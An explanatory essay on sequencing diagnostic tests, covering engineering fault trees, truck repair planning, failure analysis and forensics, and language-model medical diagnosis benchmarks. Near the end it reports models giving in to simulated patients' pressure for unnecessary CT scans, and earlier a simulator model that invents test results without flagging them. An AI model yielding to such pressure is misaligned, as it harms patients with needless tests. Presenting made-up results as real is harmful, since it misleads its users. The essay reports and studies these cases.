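Unreliable tests matter most just before a destructive repair. Raghavan and Shakeri (1999), in *Test sequencing algorithms with unreliable tests*, study how to order tests whose results make a fault more or less likely without confirming it or ruling it out. Suppose a test of part A detects nine failures in ten and gives a false alarm for one healthy part in ten. If A's failure is one of four equally likely faults, a positive result makes it only 75 per cent likely that A has failed. A technician who cuts A out after a positive result will ruin a healthy part one time in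 four.

A second positive result would raise the probability to 96 per cent, but only if the two results are independent. Pattipati and colleagues assume that repeated tests are independent. Warnquist and Nyberg, who worked on trucks, assume instead that a repeated check gives the same result until someone repairs a fault that affects it. Their assumption seems right for looking twice at the same oil stain, so the technician needs a different kind of test there. It seems wrong for an electrical reading that varies at random.

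An engineer can also limit destruction directly, without deciding what an unopened amplifier is worth. In another 1999 paper, *Test sequencing problems arising in test planning and design for testability*, Raghavan, Shakeri and Pattipati look for the tree with the lowest expected cost that stays within a given testing time. An engineer could limit teardowns instead of time, and look for the lowest-cost tree that opens no more than half of the amplifiers. In the version where opening the case reveals the burnt part, this limit rules out opening it straight away, which has a cost of 3, so the electrical tests come first, at a cost of 3.25.

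But it matters whether the limit applies to the average or to each case. Raghavan's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for sequential fault diagnosis* (1996), describes the time limit as applying to *expected* time. A similar limit on expected loss would have the same weakness as a price when disasters are rare.

The 1999 paper also looks for sequences that don't depend on the fault probabilities, which might appeal to developers whose assistant doesn't know them. One such approach, minimax, minimizes the highest possible cost, but this can put the device at greater risk. In the original amplifier example, starting with the teardown always costs 4, while starting with an electrical test can cost 5, so a workshop following minimax would open every amplifier.

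Simpson and Sheppard use a cruder method that multiplies a test's information by separate weights for time, skill and the failure rates of the parts the test covers. With equal emphasis on all three, the best first test for the missile launcher was a very quick one that required a highly skilled technician. When they squared the weight for skill, the best first test became one that took three times as long but needed much less skill. An engineer could add a weight for destructiveness in the same way, but her choice of exponent would be hard to justify because an exponent has no units, whereas she can compare a price with what people actually lose.

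### Confirming a fault before repairing it

The trees so far assume at most one fault. In the five-fault system, faults 1 and 2 together make tests 2 and 4 fail, just as fault 5 does. A technician who follows the tree will then replace a healthy part, and the system still won't work. This is a concern for equipment that people can seldom service, such as the Hubble telescope, because several faults can build up between visits.

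Pattipati and colleagues compare two ways of handling multiple faults. The simpler one keeps the single-fault tree, replaces the part it points to, and tests again if that part wasn't certain to be faulty. In the five-fault system, this has an average test cost of 2.78 and about a 1 per cent chance of replacing part 5 when it is healthy. Their "Sure" strategies keep testing until the results prove that a particular part has failed. If no remaining test can prove this, the technician replaces all the parts still suspected.

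The three Sure strategies cost between 2.54 and 2.72, and the best possible plan costs 2.41. Waiting for proof therefore reduced the cost of testing as well as the risk to healthy parts. This is one small example in which every test costs the same, and waiting for proof would be less worthwhile if the last test before a repair were very slow. But it shows that checking first does not always take longer.

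These methods also work on large systems. Pattipati and colleagues used a model from NASA's Ames Research Center to generate troubleshooting plans for the Space Shuttle's main propulsion system, which had about 7,000 sources of failure and a similar number of test points. Generating the plans took an hour and a half on a 1990s workstation. Raghavan reports that engineers used his algorithms on systems with 50,000 faults and 50,000 test points. When tests were unreliable, the algorithms could handle up to 2,000 of each. At these sizes, engineers generally accept a tree that is close to the best.

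### Scania's trucks

In a truck workshop, how much work a step takes depends on what the mechanic has already taken apart. In *Anytime Near-Optimal Troubleshooting Applied to an Auxiliary Truck Braking System*, Warnquist, Pernestål and Nyberg studied the retarder, which slows a truck by forcing oil through a rotor. To replace its oil pressure sensor, a mechanic has to drain the oil and remove the oil cooler. If she has already done both to reach something else, replacing the sensor is a much smaller job.

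Warnquist, Nyberg and Säby, who worked at the Swedish truck maker Scania or with its engineers, describe a planning program in *Troubleshooting when Action Costs are Dependent with Application to a Truck Engine*. The program tracks the probability of each fault, which the mechanic can't observe directly, and keeps a list of what is currently disassembled, which she can. A diagram records which parts have to come off before others. For each step, the program adds the cost of anything the mechanic must remove or refit. It then searches the possible steps and results for the plan with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of reassembling the truck at the end.

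To search quickly, the program first estimates what the repair would cost if a free, perfect test revealed the fault. It then adds an amount proportional to the remaining entropy to account for the checks a real mechanic would need. On the fuel injection system, this estimate was good enough that the best plan was, on average, among the first two branches the program searched. The researchers could therefore have the program skip most other branches and look further ahead.

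Researchers tested the Scania program on simulated faults in the fuel injection system, repeating a series of experiments that a colleague had run with Breese and Heckerman's algorithm. The average cost of repair was 32 per cent lower than with that algorithm. The biggest savings came when the fault was hard to isolate and the first repair was likely to be wrong. The mechanic often has to reassemble the truck completely to find out whether a repair has worked, then take it apart again if it hasn't. The program avoids some of this by having her repair several parts before she puts anything back.

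Suppose the truck is already apart and the fault is in one of two neighbouring parts, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and no test can show which. Replacing either part takes an hour, reassembly and a test drive take three hours, and taking the truck apart again takes two. If the mechanic replaces only the likelier part first, the job takes 1 + 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4 hours on average, because a wrong choice adds six hours. Replacing both parts before reassembly takes five hours in total.

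The quicker plan replaces a healthy part every time, compared with 40 per cent of the time for the slower one. It is still the better plan if a new part costs less than about 2.3 hours of the mechanic's time. The best plan can therefore include a repair that is certain to be unnecessary, because finding out which repair to skip would take too long.

Warnquist and Nyberg also ran a comparison in which each step had a fixed cost, whatever the mechanic had already taken apart. Their model of the fuel injection system had 17 components and 30 observations, nine of which came from the truck's own diagnostics before the mechanic started. Each method had ten seconds to choose each step. Over 100 simulated repairs, the average repair cost was 618.57 with Langseth and Jensen's look-ahead method. With AO*, it was 518.52 using an estimate that combined repair costs and the coding-theory bound, and 476.91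 using the entropy-based estimate.

The look-ahead method had come within a few per cent of the best plan for printers, but here it cost almost 30 per cent more than the best AO* version. After every repair, it requires a check that the machine works. For a printer that can be a test page, but for a truck it is a test drive, the most expensive check in the model. The method can therefore be wasteful for trucks even when their faults are as well understood as those of printers.

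The entropy-based estimate can be higher than the true cost, so AO* can miss the best plan, as it already could under the ten-second limit. In the retarder study, Warnquist and colleagues designed the search so that a mechanic could interrupt it at any time and use the best plan found so far. In one representative case, finding the best plan took 75 seconds, but the plan available after 30 seconds cost about the same.

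### What an assistant would have to know

Scania could build these models because it makes the trucks. The retarder model has 22 components, 23 observations and 70 possible actions, and it includes the time and materials each action takes. Engineers supplied the links between faults and symptoms and set the probabilities from their own experience and manufacturers' specifications. Simpson and Sheppard, writing about the missile launcher, say the hardest part of building a model is working out what each test result implies.

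When someone asks a chat assistant about a dead amplifier, the assistant usually has no such table, no failure rates for that amplifier and no list of costs. It can ask the owner whether she has a multimeter and whether she minds opening the case, but she is unlikely to know how often part B fails.

Feldman and colleagues note that reliable failure rates can be hard to obtain, and they assume that all components are equally likely to fail. To see how much errors matter, Warnquist and colleagues distorted the probabilities in the retarder model by random amounts. Small errors made little difference to the cost of repair, but the cost rose quickly as the errors grew. An assistant could probably manage with rough estimates, provided they weren't too rough. Developers would have to measure whether a language model's guesses are good enough, for example by comparing them with a manufacturer's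 repair records.

The missing table is probably a bigger obstacle than the missing rates. An assistant with inaccurate fault probabilities may run a useful test too late, but one without information about the amplifier's electrical tests will recommend opening the case every time. Similarly, an assistant that overlooks mild repairs will reset a laptop too soon.

### Irreversible loss

None of these studies treats irreversible loss as different in kind from other costs. Pattipati and colleagues measure the cost of a test in "time, manpower requirements, or other economic factors". Simpson and Sheppard do include how critical a component is, but this covers the harm if the component fails, not the harm a test might do. Much later, *Test sequencing for sequential system diagnosis with precedence constraints and imperfect tests* (2017) still aimed to minimise the expected cost of testing. A precedence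 constraint or a limit can rule out a destructive test that would be allowed on cost alone, but an engineer first has to recognise the danger and write the rule.

The Scania models come close to representing destructive steps, but they assume that the mechanic can refit everything she removes at a known cost, and that repairs always succeed and never cause new faults. Dismantling is therefore invasive but never destructive, and the models cannot represent a clip that snaps when she removes a cover.

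These systems could account for irreversible steps with a fairly small change. The program already tracks what has been taken apart, and some steps are possible only when certain parts are in place. An engineer could add conditions that nobody can reverse, such as "clip broken" or "disk erased". The retarder model already has a similar restriction on information. The program can use the driver's account of the problem only at the first step, so a plan that omits this question at the start can't include it later.

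Suppose both electrical tests on the amplifier need an intact circuit, and the teardown cuts through it. A technician who started with the teardown would be left with two possible faults and no way to tell them apart. If the plan has to identify the fault, the program will put the teardown last, even if the teardown is free and nobody has assigned a cost to the damage.

This works for lost evidence and lost options because both appear as steps the technician can no longer take. It doesn't protect the photographs on a phone, which don't help diagnose the battery. The program could erase them first and still find the fault, so an engineer would have to protect them with a penalty, a limit or a precedence constraint.

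## Failure analysis and digital forensics: non-destructive steps first

A precedence constraint protects only what an engineer has thought to protect. Two professions rely on a more general rule. Failure analysts examine electronic parts that have stopped working, and digital forensic examiners reconstruct what happened on a computer after a break-in. Neither is trying to repair anything. A failure analyst wants to know why the part failed so that the manufacturer can prevent the same failure in the next batch. Because the part no longer works, the only thing she can still lose is evidence, and she protects it with something close to strict ordering.

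### From the paperwork to the saw

The US military's procedure for failed microchips is Method 5003 of *MIL-STD-883E*, a large collection of Department of Defense test methods. Method 5003 dates from 1969, but engineers still use the standard. *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA)*, a NASA talk (Ochs, 2025), lists the standard as a reference.

The analyst starts with records. A purchaser can require that the part arrive with an account of the temperature and stress under which it failed, its time in service, its place in the equipment and the symptoms. In its fuller versions, the method then runs roughly as follows:

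1. Examine the outside at a magnification of at least 30 and photograph anything unusual.
2. Measure all the specified electrical parameters, then look for broken connections and short circuits.
3. X-ray the closed package if the results suggest a bad lead, overheating or loose material inside.
4. Test the seal for leaks. If the outside is dirty, clean it and measure again.
5. Carefully remove the lid, then examine and photograph the inside.
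6. Bake the part in a vacuum for two hours, measure it again and probe the circuit directly.
7. Saw through the part, or strip off its layers, to expose the suspected defect.

Method 5003 has no step for acoustic imaging, which uses ultrasound to find gaps and cracks inside a package. The wider standard includes a separate method for inspecting the bond under a chip with ultrasound. This inspection leaves the package closed, so it belongs with the X-ray, before anyone removes the lid.

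NASA's *Failure Analysis of Electronic Parts* (1975), a laboratory guide from the Goddard Space Flight Center, has a similar sequence but adds a class of "semidestructive" steps. These change the part irreversibly but normally leave its working element intact and testable. The main example is cutting off the lid, which cannot be put back as it was, though the analyst can still run current through the chip.

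Even picking up a failed part can remove evidence of why it failed. NASA's analysts had seen devices fail because of a stray external wire, almost too fine to see, that normal handling could easily have knocked off. Semitracks' *External Visual*, a guide to the first visual inspection, therefore puts that inspection straight after the paperwork and, if possible, before any electrical test.

Non-destructive steps also make the destructive ones less likely to destroy evidence or create false evidence. For example, some capacitors contain a liquid under pressure. If the analyst cuts into one near its seal, the pressure can push liquid past the seal, which will then look as though it had been leaking before the cut. An X-ray taken first shows her where to cut instead.

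### Why the order is strict

Analysts often have only one failed part and can't make another with the same history. After sawing through it, they can't test its seal or measure how it behaved when whole. CALCE, an electronics research centre at the University of Maryland, therefore starts with the least destructive techniques, so that each one can contribute data that the others don't.

She also doesn't know in advance which later tests will matter. Suppose she opens a failed transistor to look at the chip, finds corrosion, and wants to know how water got in. Removing the lid let the gas inside escape, and she can no longer test the seal. Manufacturers normally seal transistors in dry nitrogen, and a sound seal keeps water out afterwards. If she had tested the seal first and found it sound, then sampled the gas as she opened the package and found water vapour, she could have traced the water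 to the factory.

An analyst facing an unfamiliar failure has no table of faults and tests to plan from, but a rough calculation still favours starting with the non-destructive test. Suppose an X-ray takes an hour and has a one-in-fifty chance of revealing a cause that sawing would destroy. The X-ray should come first if knowing the cause is worth more than 50 hours of laboratory time. For a part that is about to go into a dozen satellites, it clearly is, and would be even if the chance were one in five hundred. Always putting non-destructive tests first then gives the same order as weighing each test's time against its expected benefit, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate either. The argument is weaker for a phone with a draining battery, because the owner mostly wants it to last the day.

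### Where analysts depart from the order

Always doing reversible checks first could postpone a phone's reset forever. Failure analysts do get to destructive steps, such as cutting a part with a saw, because they work from a finite list and skip much of it. According to NASA's guide, which gives the usual order, special circumstances often make another order more sensible, and very few analyses need even most of the listed procedures. Method 5003 lets the analyst change the sequence when earlier results justify it.

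The rule also relaxes when several parts of the same type have failed. Method 5003 then allows destructive tests on some of them in parallel with the normal sequence, provided all of them have first been through the basic examinations. NASA applies similar reasoning to opening ceramic packages. A skilled operator can shear the lids off five to ten packages in the time it takes to grind one open, but shearing is more likely to shatter the part. NASA recommends grinding for one or two parts and allows shearing for several, since the analyst can then risk losing one to save time.

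Other departures occur because a test that is harmless to most parts can damage a particular one. X-rays can harm chips built from metal-oxide-semiconductor transistors, a very common type, so NASA tells analysts to consider the risk before X-raying them. The liquid used to test for large leaks can enter a leaky package and wash away the evidence inside. It can also plug a small leak, so the analyst tests for small leaks first.

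NASA's guide rejects some analysts' proposal to drop the large-leak test from failure analysis, calling it an "extreme position" that removes the need for a decision but may repeatedly lose useful information. The same objection applies to any blanket ban on risky checks, including one a developer might impose on an assistant, because such a ban rules out a test even in the many cases where it would do no harm.

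### Forensics: the most perishable evidence first

A dead chip in a drawer will be much the same next week. A computer that someone has just broken into is changing all the time, and its examiner has to work in a different order. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, set out the standard version, which practitioners know as RFC 3227. It tells administrators to collect evidence in *order of volatility*, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. For a typical system, they list:

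1. the processor's registers and cache, which hold what it is working on at that instant;
2. the main memory, the list of running programs and the tables that direct network traffic;
3. temporary file systems;
4. the disk;
5. relevant logs on other machines;
6. the physical set-up and the layout of the network;
7. archived media.

This order can put a more intrusive step before a milder one. Copying the disk of a switched-off computer changes almost nothing on it. To copy the memory, the examiner has to run a program on the live machine, which overwrites part of that memory. An examiner who started with the mildest step would switch the computer off and copy the disk, losing the contents of the memory. Brezinski and Killalea tell administrators not to shut down until they have finished collecting evidence, partly because an intruder may have altered the shutdown routine to destroy it.

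Failure analysts rank steps by how much damage they do, because the main danger to the evidence is the analyst's own work. On a live computer, waiting also destroys evidence, so a forensic examiner ranks the evidence by how long it will last. Both handling and delay can destroy data on a failing hard disk, so copying the data should come before finding the fault.

Unlike chip analysts, who may have only one specimen, examiners can work on a duplicate of a disk. They first make a *bit-level copy*, which reproduces every bit on the disk and not just the files that the system lists. They then copy that copy and analyze the second one, because merely opening files can change the recorded times of last access. If an analysis goes wrong, they can make another working copy and start again, so the order of the remaining steps hardly matters. This is also why Brezinski and Killalea put collection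 before analysis whenever an examiner has to choose.

Forensic examiners have their own reasons for departing from the order. Brezinski and Killalea advise administrators to cut off outside access before collecting anything, since an intruder who is still connected can alter evidence. But unplugging the network cable can trigger a program that wipes the machine when it goes offline. To protect privacy, administrators should also not search personal files without good reason to think an incident has occurred.

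Brezinski and Killalea do not insist that every administrator follow the guidelines after every break-in. Collecting evidence takes considerable effort, and reinstalling the system is the "easy option". An administrator who only wants the server running again may reasonably choose to reinstall, but won't know how the intruder got in. For those who do collect evidence, the guidelines recommend a procedure that minimizes the decisions they must make during the crisis.

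### An experiment in which looking removes an option

Models that diagnose faults would need to recognise when a check can do harm. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can do this when an invented rule causes the harm. The agent reads a short story with a goal, may look at two or three records, and then travels back in time once to change what happened. Under the "lock" rule, the agent can't change any fact it has read, while under the "info" rule, reading has no such effect.

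In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head loaded onto its van and has to go to the correct parade gate. There is only a 30 per cent chance that the head is already loaded, but the agent can go back and load it. A notice names the gate, and a photo shows whether the head was left behind. Under the lock rule, the best plan is to read the notice, ignore the photo and load the head, which always works. If the agent looks at the photo first, there is a 70 per cent chance that it sees the head still on its stand and can no longer load it, so its overall chance of success falls to 30 per cent.

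Zhang built 60 such worlds. In 30 of them, the agent should leave one record, the trap, unread. In another 15, it has to read a key record that locks nothing it needs, and in the last 15, the key record locks a fact but is still worth reading. An agent therefore can't do well simply by reading less. The worlds are small enough for an exact solver to calculate the best possible chance of success after the agent has read any set of records, and so how much each move lowers that chance. In the trap worlds, perfect play succeeds 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 41 per cent when the agent reads the trap first and then plays perfectly.

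Five models each played every world 12 times under each version of the rule, for a total of 360 attempts at the trap worlds per version. Zhang also tried adding the sentence "In other words, reading a record can make some changes impossible" to the rule. Another version had a similar reminder under every record, including the harmless ones, and a third stated which fact each record would lock. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model read the trap.

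| Model | Lock rule alone | One reminder in the rule | Reminder on every record | Locked fact named on every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39 | 27 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72 | 71 | 70 | 81 |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading was harmless. They also applied the lock rule after a trap read had blocked the change they needed. Haiku and Luna hardly ever attempted the change, and Sonnet usually predicted that its attempt would fail. But they didn't apply the rule when deciding whether to read. In a story about framing calligraphy scrolls, Haiku calculated that acting at once would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. It noted that looking at a photo might make success impossible, but looked anyway, which halved its chances.

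The single reminder removed between a third and a half of these three models' trap reads, and the reminder on every record removed most of them. Naming the locked fact had no clear further benefit, so the models could work out what each record would lock. With the repeated reminder, they still read the useful record in at least 95 per cent of attempts in trap worlds that contained one. Zhang did not test the repeated reminder in worlds where a record locks something but is worth reading, where excessive caution would be most likely to show.

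The exact percentages depend on the wording. When Zhang paraphrased the lock rule, Sonnet's trap reads rose to 77 per cent and Luna's fell to 25. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the stories and served as their blind reader, and Zhang has not yet had people validate them.

In real diagnosis, the damage comes from the physical act of getting information, such as opening a package and letting the gas out, and knowing a fact doesn't stop anyone from changing it. The trap rates therefore don't estimate how often a model would recommend a destructive check. They could be too high, because a model has probably been trained on plenty of advice about preserving evidence on a hacked computer and on few examples of this kind of time travel. They could also be too low, because Zhang's prompt states the rule in full, while an assistant asked about a dead relay has to work out unprompted that a leak test might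 wash away the evidence.

The comparison between versions is more relevant to real diagnosis than the rates. It shows that a model can know what will be lost by looking and still treat looking as harmless, which a quiz about the rule would not reveal. Software that lets an agent use any "read-only" tool without asking could miss the same mistake, because a tool can leave the system unchanged and still use up the last chance to do something else.

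Zhang suggests that a warning might work better if it appeared in each tool's description rather than once in the agent's general instructions, but did not test this. The only related result Zhang cites comes from another benchmark, where hints about the tools' effects in their documentation made no measurable difference.

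## Medical diagnosis by language models when every test has a price

In medicine, a step meant only to gather information often affects the patient's body. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, and a biopsy removes tissue. Tests also cost money, which is much easier to measure than physical harm. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, in which a model has to request every fact about a patient and is charged for every test.

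### From a published case to an encounter

The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes difficult hospital cases with the reasoning that led to each diagnosis. The Microsoft researchers used 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025. Each case runs to several pages, but the model starts with only two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or give its diagnosis.

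A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answers as the "Gatekeeper". It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but reveals only what a doctor would learn from the question asked or test ordered. It doesn't interpret results, and it rejects vague requests such as "blood work".

Models and doctors often ask for tests that nobody ran on the real patient. In early trials the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available", so they could tell that they had departed from what the original doctors did. It now makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, without saying that it is invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and flagged eight, but decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

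Another model, OpenAI's o3, grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning that any missing detail would leave the treatment largely unchanged. When physicians graded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with o3's grades on five, and thought four of those were too strict.

Software prices each test by matching it to a standard billing code and looking up that code in a large US health system's 2023 price list. A visit costs $300 and covers physical examination and any number of questions, but it ends when the model orders a test. Any later question requires another $300 visit, so the model saves money by asking its questions before ordering tests.

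### A panel played by one model

The researchers also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, which has a single model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and Dr. Checklist catches invalid test names and inconsistent reasoning.

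Dr. Stewardship keeps costs down by suggesting a cheaper test where one would give the same information and vetoing expensive tests that are unlikely to help. Together, Dr. Test-Chooser and Dr. Stewardship roughly follow the engineers' rule of information per unit of cost, but by discussion instead of a formula. In the budgeted version, the panel also gets an estimated price for each test and can cancel tests before paying for them.

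In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons the patient could have encountered in the hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

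A cheap test can also be missed because nobody thinks of it. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disease and ordered test after test without finding the cause. The panel noticed that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

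### Accuracy and cost per case

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct (per cent) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budgeted | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the other figures cover all 304. The models did somewhat better on the recent cases than on the full set, so the different samples don't explain the gap.

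The panel cut o3's costs by up to 70 per cent without making it less accurate, but mentioning prices in o3's prompt might have achieved part of that saving without the panel. The prompt for models working alone includes the instruction to "ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis" but doesn't mention cost. The 2025 paper doesn't include a test of o3 alone with a prompt that mentions prices, or of the panel without Dr. Stewardship.

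Low spending isn't always a sign of good judgement. Nori and colleagues found that weaker models often spent little because they considered few diseases and never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one.

Going from the budgeted panel to the combined panels raises accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and the cost by $4,788 per case, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. The combined version would also be hard on a real patient. It runs several panels independently and then picks the best diagnosis, so the patient would undergo every test that any panel ordered.

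### What the price leaves out

Nori and colleagues use price partly as a "helpful proxy" for other burdens, including invasiveness and the wait for results. They say a system for real patients would need to consider invasiveness, risk and discomfort as well as cost. The proxy works when an invasive test is also expensive, as surgery usually is, but it can fail when a harmless scan costs more than a test that uses a needle.

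Ranking tests by cost can put a riskier test first, even when the cost includes treating complications. Suppose a $1,200 scan and a $900 needle biopsy would each settle the diagnosis, but one biopsy in a hundred causes bleeding that requires a $20,000 hospital stay. Adding the expected hospital bill raises the biopsy's cost to $1,100, which is still less than the scan's. The scan should go first only if a bleed is counted as a loss of more than $30,000, which means valuing the patient's suffering and danger at over $10,000. The risk also varies between patients, since someone taking blood thinners is more likely to bleed, but the list price is the same for everyone.

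Total cost is also a poor measure of how well a model sequences tests. A model that requests both the scan and the biopsy spends $2,100 whichever comes first. A bad sequence raises the total only if running one test earlier would have made another unnecessary. Because the simulated patient can't be injured, an unnecessary biopsy adds only its list price.

Nori and colleagues published a transcript in which the sequence of tests is partly good and partly doubtful. A 63-year-old woman was breathless and swollen, and scans had shown thickened tissue around her kidneys, heart and main blood vessels. The system asked 15 questions and then ordered inexpensive blood tests, as a cautious doctor might. The results made its leading diagnosis less likely. It then ordered a needle biopsy of the tissue near a kidney in the same round as plain X-rays of her legs, without waiting for the X-ray results.

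The X-rays could have shown a bone pattern typical of Erdheim-Chester disease, the rare disorder the woman had, but the system committed to the biopsy before seeing them. Dr. Stewardship approved the round because it had at most three tests, with no duplicates, and because it considered a biopsy essential. The woman would probably have needed one anyway, since the tissue also revealed a mutation that guides treatment. But if the X-rays had pointed to something else, it would have been too late to cancel the biopsy.

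Ordering tests one at a time would avoid this. On the 56 most recent cases, it also lowered the cost per case from $5,084 to $3,991, and the system made 47 correct diagnoses either way. The researchers kept the batches because physicians considered them more realistic. Taking blood once for three tests is easier on a patient than taking it three times. A sensible compromise would be to order the blood tests and X-rays together and wait for the results before ordering the biopsy.

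### Counting invasive and unnecessary tests

An evaluator needs to record which tests are invasive before it can detect premature biopsies. *GraphDx* (2026), a system in which several models work together on a diagnosis, has a language model label each test's invasiveness as low, moderate or high, separately from its cost. The low class includes X-rays and blood tests, the moderate class includes needles, catheters and injected contrast dye, and the high class includes surgery. A needle biopsy could therefore get the same label as a scan with dye. An X-ray counts as low even though the radiation exposure is irreversible.

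*DynamicDx* (2026), a study of diagnosis from video, comes closest to counting badly chosen tests. Two clinical raters scored lists of ten tests for 71 video clips without knowing the source of each list. They judged 3.4 to 3.6 tests per list unnecessary in the model's lists, compared with 2.6 to 3.1 in fixed checklists and 5.8 to 7.7 in random lists. The raters gave the model's lists and the checklists similar overall scores.

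A fixed list written in advance therefore wasted slightly fewer tests than the model's own choices. But this count gives an unnecessary blood test the same weight as an unnecessary biopsy and leaves out the order of the tests, so it doesn't show which approach was gentler on patients.

Premature tests are hard to count from the order of requests alone. In a transcript in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model investigating possible myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, requested a marrow biopsy one turn before it asked by name for a simple blood-protein test. But it had already asked twice for myeloma markers or protein studies, and the simulation had told it they were unavailable. An evaluator who looked only at the order of the two named tests would miss those earlier requests and could count the biopsy as premature. One transcript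 can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that denying a model a less invasive test can lead it to request a more invasive one.

Patients can also pressure models into ordering unnecessary tests. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients used persuasion tactics to get care they didn't need. On average, models gave in to 44.0 per cent of requests for CT scans, compared with 27.2 per cent of requests for opioid painkillers. The study's explanation is that a scan's harms are uncertain and distant. They include radiation and chance findings that lead to anxiety and invasive follow-up tests, such as a biopsy that nobody would otherwise have ordered. Another possible explanation is that developers train models to be especially careful with opioids, and the comparison can't separate the two.

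### Rare cases, generalist doctors and simulated patients

The test conditions help explain the physicians' low score of 19.9 per cent. All of them were generalists, and they couldn't use search engines, colleagues or textbooks. The researchers barred outside sources because the answers to the cases are online, and they acknowledge that a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They also ask whether the fairer comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital team.

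A newer version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly addresses this. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22 per cent without references and 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO scored 83 per cent. A version designed to save money scored 81 per cent at less than half the cost of the systems it was compared with. References helped the doctors, but most of the gap remained. The researchers still didn't test specialist teams. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the news site TechCrunch also criticised this omission.

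The choice of cases is a bigger problem for judging the order of tests. Every patient in the 2025 benchmark had a disease, often a rare one. Nori and colleagues say they therefore couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose disease in a healthy person. Habitually ordering one more test is useful with such patients, but in an ordinary clinic it would lead to many unnecessary needle procedures.

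The *Science* version adds more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. Its advantage over doctors therefore extends beyond rare diseases. But Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel itself has limited benefit in emergencies, and that its benefit depends heavily on the underlying model.

Two results make it unlikely that the models relied only on memory of the published cases. The researchers report that the system did about as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ends. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) separately tested o3 on the same kind of case. After the first event in each case, o3 included the right disease in its list of possibilities only 27 per cent of the time, and its accuracy rose with each further event.

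The simulated patients remain a weakness. The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it generates a result, so its simulated biopsies probably give clearer answers than real ones, which sometimes miss the diseased tissue. This would make invasive tests look more useful than they are. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. According to 박's report, Microsoft also intends to release its evaluation code and cost-estimation method. Other researchers could then add a penalty for bodily harm and see whether the ranking changes.

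### Newer models and training on test costs

Microsoft's finding that a model can be both more accurate and cheaper than doctors doesn't hold in every study. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those chosen by physicians. In Microsoft's experiment, o3 alone cost 2.6 times as much as the physicians, so the two studies broadly agree about models without a cost-conscious panel.

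Newer models still have trouble with the process of diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests them in simulated consultations, where they have to ask the necessary questions, use the required tools and name the disease. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 29.4 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 24.3 per cent. In one smaller run, Astra got the diagnosis right 86 per cent of the time but met the tool requirements only 46 per cent.

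Test prices don't capture the time pressure of a real emergency. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) uses records of real patients with chest pain and charges models for each piece of evidence. It tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best was right in about half the cases, and every model missed at least a quarter of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment. When a patient needs urgent treatment, a cheap and harmless test can be a bad first step if it delays the one that would reveal a heart attack.

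Developers can also train a model to take test costs into account instead of using a panel. *CDPR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning that rewards the individual steps of a diagnosis as well as the final answer. The resulting model has only 4 billion parameters, but it had the best average accuracy and the lowest average test cost across three sets of cases. Systems in which several models deliberated tended to spend more, because each round of discussion led to requests for more confirmatory tests. Dr. Stewardship's veto may protect Microsoft's panel from these extra costs.

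*MedAction* (2026) reports costs turn by turn, which gives a limited view of the order in which a trained model spends money. On 100 hard cases, the trained model's accuracy was 70 per cent, compared with 46 per cent before training and 62 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini. Its tests cost an average of $1,011 per case, compared with $841 before training and $1,162 for o3-mini.

| Average total spent after | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
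|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $352 | $631 | $922 | $1,142 |
| After training | $264 | $549 | $823 | $1,110 |
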